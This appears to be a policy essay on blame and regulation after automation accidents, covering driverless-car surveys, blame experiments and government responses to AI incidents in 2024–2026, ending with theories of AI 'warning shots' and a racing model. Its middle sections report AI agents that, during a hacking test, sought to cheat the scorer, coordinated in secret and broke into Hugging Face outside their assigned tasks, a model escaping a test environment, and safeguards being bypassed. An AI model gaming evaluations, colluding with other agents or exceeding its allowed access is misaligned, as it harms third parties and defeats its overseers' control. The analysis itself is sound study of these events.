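Gallup asked some of the same questions in 2018 and October 2025. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%, according to James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. The share who would own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19%. Gallup surveyed the 718 adults in the 2018 sample five weeks after the Tempe crash, so the unchanged 19% does not rule out an effect of the crash on demand.

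In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding probably reassures some people, but those who choose to ride are also likely to be less afraid beforehand. A University of Texas at Austin survey of 8,567 adults at about the same time found that 24.7% felt comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, close to the 23% in Pew's survey who would be at least somewhat comfortable.

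Researchers disagree about whether Americans are becoming more comfortable with self-driving cars. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported in October that Americans may be warming to robotaxis. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis and private self-driving cars fell between 2019 and 2025 among licensed drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation.

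People do not need a famous accident nearby to be alarmed by self-driving cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy, although the best-known accidents happened in the United States.

### The moral crumple zone

A frightened public may still blame a person instead of the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the blamed operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

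In a 2019 article, Elish developed the idea from official reports and news coverage of past accidents. One was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and much of the coverage focused on their mistakes. Elish argued that automation had contributed to those mistakes, because pilots who rarely fly by hand get little practice for an emergency.

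Case studies like these can show that the pattern exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. The Tempe crash fits the pattern well, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. The 737 MAX case fits only until the second crash, when most of the blame moved from Lion Air and its crew to Boeing.

### Experiments on shared blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested the pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in,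 so both were at fault. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, as happened in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less.

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might under-react to faults in automated cars. They warned that juries could fail to regulate the cars properly if safety standards were left to them, and suggested that federal law might be necessary. Their result implies that crashes with a human backup driver will produce relatively little public pressure for such a law.

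Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In 2019 Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu published five experiments in which a total of 1,267 participants read about crashes that differed only in whether a human or a computer was driving. Participants judged a crash involving a self-driving car to be more severe, even when someone else had caused it. The researchers attributed this to participants' existing negative feelings about self-driving cars. In a later study, Liu and Du found that when a human and an automated system shared control of a car, people judged a crash more harshly if the automated system had caused it.

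These findings can be reconciled because the studies examined different situations. Liu and colleagues compared reactions to separate crashes, while Awad and colleagues found the under-reaction when a careless human and a faulty machine were in the same car. People may dislike machine errors in general and still blame the human when both are at fault. A forecast that the public will blame the machine is therefore more likely to hold for fully driverless cars than for cars with a backup driver.

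In 2025 Sherwood News reported a survey in which nearly 90% of people said Tesla would be at least partly to blame for deaths involving its "full self-driving" technology. Someone who gave Tesla 10% of the blame and the driver 90% could answer yes, so the result doesn't show that most people would mainly blame Tesla. Blaming a company can also lead to a lawsuit without any new regulation. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver 67%, but ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

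### Whether one failure damages trust in other machines

Sweeping regulation is more likely if people take one failure as a sign that similar machines are dangerous too. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied a simpler version of this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants could earn money for accurately forecasting outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones. All participants then chose to rely on either the model or a human forecaster.

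Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. The choice involved real money, so it is better evidence than a stated opinion, but a bad forecast about a student is much less serious than a death.

The aversion is fairly easy to reduce. In a follow-up study published in 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, in AAA's 2020 poll, 72% of Americans said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong, and 69% said they would feel safer with a human backup driver. Companies that offer this kind of human control also put a person in a position to be blamed.

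Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested whether distrust spreads from one system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), they reported 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on government uses of AI, such as allocating benefits. Participants learned that either an algorithm or an official had made a mistake, then estimated how likely another algorithm or official was to fail. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the official's. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much alike but humans as individuals.

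This is the best experimental support for the idea that one accident could lead to rules for a whole technology. The spread is probably limited, because participants were judging similar systems doing similar work. In the AAA Foundation's survey, comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with robotaxis fell. People apparently don't view all automated vehicles alike, which would help explain why the Tempe and Boeing crashes did not lead to general laws on automation.

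### Support for regulation after an AI incident

Few experiments have tested whether reading about an AI incident increases support for regulation. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports two similar experiments, though they concern deliberate misuse instead of an accident. In both, Americans who read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters were significantly more likely than a control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use. In one, they also favoured stricter oversight of AI in elections and putting safety ahead of innovation.

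The reaction therefore went well beyond elections, as the forecasters would have expected. But in one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban on AI without having read about any deception. With so much support for such a drastic measure, some respondents were probably expressing general unease and had not considered the drawbacks of a ban.

Participants in experiments like this usually read one story and answer immediately. No company tells them that a rule would lead to job losses, no other news distracts them, and nobody asks them again a year later. The results measure a first reaction, before most of the pressures that weakened the rules on trading algorithms and cockpit alerts could affect it.

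Real incidents can also end before governments get involved. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes how a Twitter user tested the site's photo-cropping algorithm in 2020 by posting long images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The algorithm cropped out Obama each time. Thousands of people could see the result, and many repeated the test with their own pictures. Shaffer Shane notes that these posts attributed the racism to the algorithm, although its causes were more complicated. Twitter soon abandoned the algorithm. People had blamed the machine, as the forecasters expected, but the company's voluntary response removed much of the reason for a law.

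Even strong and lasting support for regulation may not produce any. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 US adult citizens that May, 71% wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, including 49% who wanted them *much* more regulated, and only 6% wanted less regulation. Similar shares of Democrats (67%) and Republicans (69%) were worried. Half opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town, while 31% supported it. Yet eight years after Herzberg's death, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of self-driving cars. YouGov didn't ask what people would give up for more regulation or whether the issue would change their vote, both of which legislators have to consider.

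## Government responses to AI incidents from 2024 to 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Forecasters in the 2000s had imagined a computer causing harm through a decision that nobody supervised, and this incident fits that description better than MCAS or the flash crash does. Officials are still responding, so it is too early to say whether the incident will trigger the sweeping regulation those forecasters predicted.

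### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

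OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone and attack only a designated target. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and on 8 July set up a shared message board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next five days.

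About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not arranged for it to do so. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Hugging Face interpreted the motive slightly differently and thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. There are no reports of injuries.

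The investigators had unusual access, but only for six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but weak evidence of whether managers should have prevented it, because OpenAI's own handling of the incident was outside the investigators' remit.

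This was an automation accident in the sense used here, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face.

### Blame for OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. Attention went straight to the company because there was no pilot or backup driver to blame.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (complaint quoted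 in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply may not help much as a legal defence, and it could backfire politically because an industry-wide problem is a reason to regulate every developer.

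Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at a hearing that criminal hacking laws usually require proof of a person's intent, which is difficult to establish when an autonomous system did the hacking. He suggested strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain serious harms even if nobody was careless (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

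### Five months of official steps

| Date in 2026 | Days after the attack began | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 12 | "Kill switch" bill in the House | Bill only |
| 3 August | 23 | House cybersecurity panel asks OpenAI for a briefing | Request |
| August | | Coalition of 15 states demands transparency from OpenAI | Request |
| 9 September | 60 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | Request for answers by 1 October |
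| 29 September | 80 | President Trump and six companies sign an AI accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | 81 | Senate hearing; California serves a subpoena | The subpoena is compulsory, for OpenAI alone |
| 4 October | 85 | Trump announces an AI task force | No new law |
| 16 November | 128 | California sues OpenAI | Could end in court orders against OpenAI |
| 3 December | 145 | The six companies accept deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |
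| Early December | About 145 | Three bills would let the government block dangerous models | Bills or drafts only |

By early December, only the subpoena had compelled anyone to do anything. The subpoena used powers California already had, and so does the lawsuit, which is based on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require the most powerful models to have an off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The two men had probably been working on the bill before the disclosure, as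 the theory of policy windows would predict, but it did not pass.

Senate leaders came closer to a deal in September, when Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI developers, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce a bill before the November elections.

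Trump opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted in mid-September. Disagreement among senators about China was another obstacle. At the hearing, the Republican Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters worried about a competitive disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not settle this disagreement, which has little to do with that incident.

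The accord that Trump signed instead covers SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At first it contained no dates. The companies have now agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies face no penalty for missing a date, according to Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

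The bills of early December are much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The liability provision closely fits the Hugging Face case. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and neither chamber had passed any of the three bills.

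### Policies that were already under way

The break-in did not cause all of the government action that followed it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order, signed by 2 June, that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess powerful models before release. The order gave the government no power to block a launch. Officials met the companies in early August and finalised a testing framework under the order, but had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Seen alone, the August meeting could make the framework look like a response to the July attack.

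*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites people familiar with the Senate negotiations who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for the talks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more hacks by AI agents came to light in August. The effect of the July attack probably can't be separated from that of the summer's other alarming events.

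The most forceful federal action of the period came before the break-in. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. It had been able to act without waiting for a disaster because it already had the power and needed only a reason to use it.

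The voluntary measures should not be dismissed entirely, because a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can take its product off the market within days. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the government has more control than the written rules give it. But a new president could abandon this informal control without asking Congress.

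### Responses in Britain and China

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal, and no other government is bound by it. Business Quarter (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

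China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. That was also a statement of intent. The July attack may have influenced either government, but both had worked on AI policy for years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

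Chatbots have already led to binding laws, though there was less talk of superintelligence. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

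New York enacted a law on "companion" chatbots in May 2025 that requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California followed on 13 October 2025 with SB 243, which requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue. Garcia campaigned for the law, which the governor signed less than a year after she filed her case. On the same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

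SB 243 meets the minimum for sweeping regulation because it binds a whole class of product, though a narrow one. Yet the deaths do not look much like a focusing event. They happened separately and in private, and most people learned of them months later from a lawsuit. Bereaved parents campaigned for regulation, as others had after the Colgan Air crash, and few politicians want to defend a product that talks to children about suicide. The remedies were also cheap and easy to explain.

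It is less clear that these were automation accidents. A suicide usually has several causes, and the parties dispute whether a chatbot was a main one. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

States have since brought some of the lawsuits themselves. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which its attorney general called a first for any state. The complaint has ten counts and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida also wants a court to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*,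 2026). OpenAI says it already has strong protections for young users.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest incident of the period, and the hardest to classify, was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

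Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

If people chose the target from an old map, the strike was a human error that AI may have sped up. It could fairly be called an automation accident if officers approved hundreds of computer-generated targets without time to check them, because their approval was then close to a formality. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The NTSB published a detailed explanation of the Tempe crash within 20 months. When the organisation that used the machine also controls the investigation, the public may never learn enough to assign the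 blame, even if the death toll is a hundred times larger than Tempe's.

### Laws with no single disaster behind them

The broadest AI laws now on the books did not follow an accident.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | Bans on some uses; safety duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
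| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, before any of the incidents above. Its penalties go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the laws that followed the flash crash, the Tempe death and the Boeing crashes, it applies across industries, from recruitment software to medical devices. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the successful launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed them what the technology could do.

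The EU's AI Act has also begun to face the kind of pressure that weakened the Boeing alerting rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor had its fines cut before signing. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), down from $10 million in the original bill.

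The Illinois law is very unlikely to have been a response to the break-in, although the governor signed it in the same month. The state legislature normally finishes its spring session by the end of May, so it had almost certainly passed the bill before the agents found their message board. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The White House accord asks six companies to hire auditors a year or more before Illinois can require audits, but Illinois can enforce its rule.

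Fear of disaster influenced these laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly address catastrophic risks, and their sponsors argued for acting before a catastrophe happened. Persistent campaigning by safety groups, a few committed legislators and a fast-moving technology were enough to get the laws passed without one. Their requirements are fairly light, though, and mostly involve publishing plans and reporting incidents. A forecaster could reasonably reply that stronger rules, such as a licence that the government can refuse, would take a disaster.

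The July attack may still help these laws survive. The mid-September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". If the attack does help preserve existing laws, a count of new statutes won't show it.

### A provisional score for the July 2026 break-in

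| Measure | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Speed | 81 days to a subpoena; no new binding rule or statute after nearly five months |
| Legal force | A voluntary accord, and a state lawsuit under existing law |
| Breadth | Six companies under the accord; OpenAI alone in the lawsuit |
| Cost to industry | Low so far, apart from OpenAI's own repairs and legal costs |
| Survival | Too early to judge |

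On these measures, the response is smaller than the one to the flash crash, after which regulators put new trading rules in place within 35 days. It is much smaller than the response to 9/11, after which Congress passed two major laws within 69 days.

California's lawsuit could raise the cost considerably, or hardly at all. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

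80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would barely notice. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, and with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users that could produce an enormous sum. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order.

The lack of a statute after five months is weak evidence that none will come. Even the drug-safety law that followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, the fastest of the four disaster laws compared earlier, took about eight months. Strong bills now exist, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as Hashim and colleagues note. However, Trump can still veto what Congress passes.

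The agents accessed five datasets, and people who had never heard of Hugging Face lost nothing. It is somewhat surprising that such a small loss led to a Senate hearing, a presidential task force and a lawsuit by the largest US state within 130 days. The Tempe crash killed a woman and got less attention from the federal government. Five months is far too short to judge how long these responses will last, and the yardstick's five-year check falls in July 2031.

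## Theories of AI warning shots and what the record can tell them

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) was an early article to describe the July 2026 break-in that way. It appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed its role. Writers on AI safety had been arguing for years about whether such an incident would change anything. Their theories lead to different advice for people who want strict rules. They can wait for a disaster if one is enough to bring those rules, but otherwise they lose time by waiting.

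### The hopeful view

Optimists expect a limited AI disaster to bring cooperation between governments or strict domestic rules. They start from the fact that politicians rarely accept large sacrifices because of a forecast about a technology few of them understand. After a disaster, politicians can respond to a failure that has already happened instead of judging a forecast. They also know that everyone else has seen the failure, so a legislator who would have looked foolish calling for limits on AI a month earlier is no longer alone.

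Chernobyl is the best precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They could move quickly partly because both sides already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose experts could draft the texts. But the treaties did not regulate how anyone built or ran a reactor. A treaty on plant safety followed only in 1994.

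A shock can also move a government to act when nobody gets hurt. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds US research, had tripled. But the United States was trying to catch up, and an alarming display of AI by a rival could likewise lead to more AI development and no new limits.

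The hopeful view predicts that a visible disaster will lead to broad, binding rules, and past accidents can test this. The flash crash and the 737 MAX crashes each led to rules for a whole sector, but the Tempe death did not, and none of the three led to rules for automation in general. No automated system has caused a disaster that killed thousands of people in several countries, so the response to an AI disaster on that scale remains unknown.

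### Preparing before the disaster

Other writers think a disaster helps only if people already understand the risk and have proposals ready. If an AI system running hospital equipment killed several thousand intensive care patients because it decided that death would reduce their suffering, the news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on a different explanation or lost interest.

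Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar position in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligent AI. They accept that a fairly small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. Their precedent is the invasion of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with the 9/11 attacks. Some US officials had already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. A ban on superintelligence would similarly need officials who already wanted one.

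*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an "Off Switch" that governments could build in advance. It is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand, including ways to monitor the specialised chips that AI development needs. Governments could build it without committing to use it. This is the most practical version of the preparatory view, because people who disagree about the danger could still want the option.

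Several incidents comparable to the July break-in drew little political reaction in the months before it, so comparing them offers a rough test of what makes an incident matter. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that its Mythos model had escaped from a confined test environment and posted on public web pages, though nobody had told it to.

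The essay suggests that the July incident got more attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance. This is only partly convincing. Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese operation, which made front pages, yet Congress did little more than hold a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The July incident was also different because no human attacker was behind it and OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw.

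People with other aims can prepare too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the chip company Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Platformer sees the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while regulators consider limiting them. An article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI had also turned the crisis to its advantage, since warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise its power.

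If preparation matters, laws should pass faster when a proposal is ready. The evidence from earlier disasters is mixed, since the ready-made power-grid standards took longer to pass than the pilot rules that followed the Colgan Air crash. It is much harder to test whether the public needs a shared understanding of the risk. Nobody measured how well people understood flight-control software before the 737 MAX crashes, and supporters of this view can blame any weak response on too little preparation.

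### The pandemic as a practice run

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, made a more pessimistic argument from COVID-19. In early 2021 he had urged people concerned about AI to work on pandemic policy for practice. An obvious aim was to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. Few researchers wanted to do this work, governments often funded it, and the pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares argued that if governments could not agree on a ban even then, they would not restrain AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it.

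Commenters replied that one failure proves little. Governments had acted strongly after 9/11, and they had fixed the year-2000 computer bug and helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons without waiting for a catastrophe. One commenter had worked on British policy during the pandemic and found it fairly easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that controlling AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so ordinary competence would not be enough.

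Soares's claim that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" has become less accurate. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order applied only to US government money, and *If Anyone Builds It* still found little or no global coordination that August. The outcome is therefore better evidence against a quick international response than against any response at all.

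### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Competition could absorb even a shock that everybody understood. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Five quantities matter:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe.
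- *D* is what a disaster would cost each country.
- *I* is what the leader invests.
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The argument then takes four steps.

1. The leader gets its share of the prize if the AGI is safe, suffers the disaster if it is not, and pays for the investment. Its expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
2. The follower gets the rest of the prize, if any, and suffers the same disaster. Its expected payoff is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.
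3. A country will try to be first when leading pays more than following. Both payoffs include (1 − *π*)*D*, so this term disappears from the comparison.
4. What remains is a threshold. Each country races once the value of AGI exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), and *D* does not appear in it.

A country that ignored its rival and considered only whether deployment was worthwhile would use a different threshold, (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which does rise with the cost of disaster. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect a net loss. The table uses invented numbers, with an investment of 10, an 80% chance of safety and nothing for the follower.

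| Cost of disaster | Value at which countries race | Value at which deployment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 |

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country avoids the war by not striking first, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a country if its rival goes ahead and the rival's system fails.

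On this account a warning shot has no effect by itself. It persuades both countries that a disaster would be worse than they thought, which raises *D*, but *D* has already cancelled out. It could speed up the race if each country thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. If *D* is 1,000, a country that puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 79% has a racing threshold of zero. It would deploy an AGI with no economic value to stop its rival from deploying one it considers slightly more dangerous.

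### Where the model is open to doubt

The algebra is correct that the cost of disaster cancels, but the threshold still depends on the probability of safety, which a warning shot seems at least as likely to change. If the break-in convinced both governments that the chance of a safe AGI was 50% instead of 80%, the racing threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. That would be only a weak deterrent, because with an AGI worth 100, the chance of safety would have to fall below 10% before either country preferred to come second.

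The assumption that matters most is that if one country holds back, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that there is some chance, *r*, that the rival would hold back too, in which case there is no prize and no disaster. With nothing for the follower, the advantage of deploying over waiting becomes

*πV* − *I* − *r*(1 − *π*)*D*.

The cost of disaster now affects the decision again. With an AGI worth 100 and a disaster cost of 1,000, waiting is better if *r* is above 35%. If a warning shot raises the estimated cost to 10,000, that threshold falls to 3.5%. A frightening incident could then matter a great deal, as long as each side sees some real chance that the other will stop.

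Tan discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they modelled countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas this race is already under way and each side expects the other to accelerate. The claim about expectations depends on what American and Chinese leaders believe, which algebra cannot settle. The model also compares leading with following at a single moment. Tan assumes that more time for research makes AGI safer, but leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

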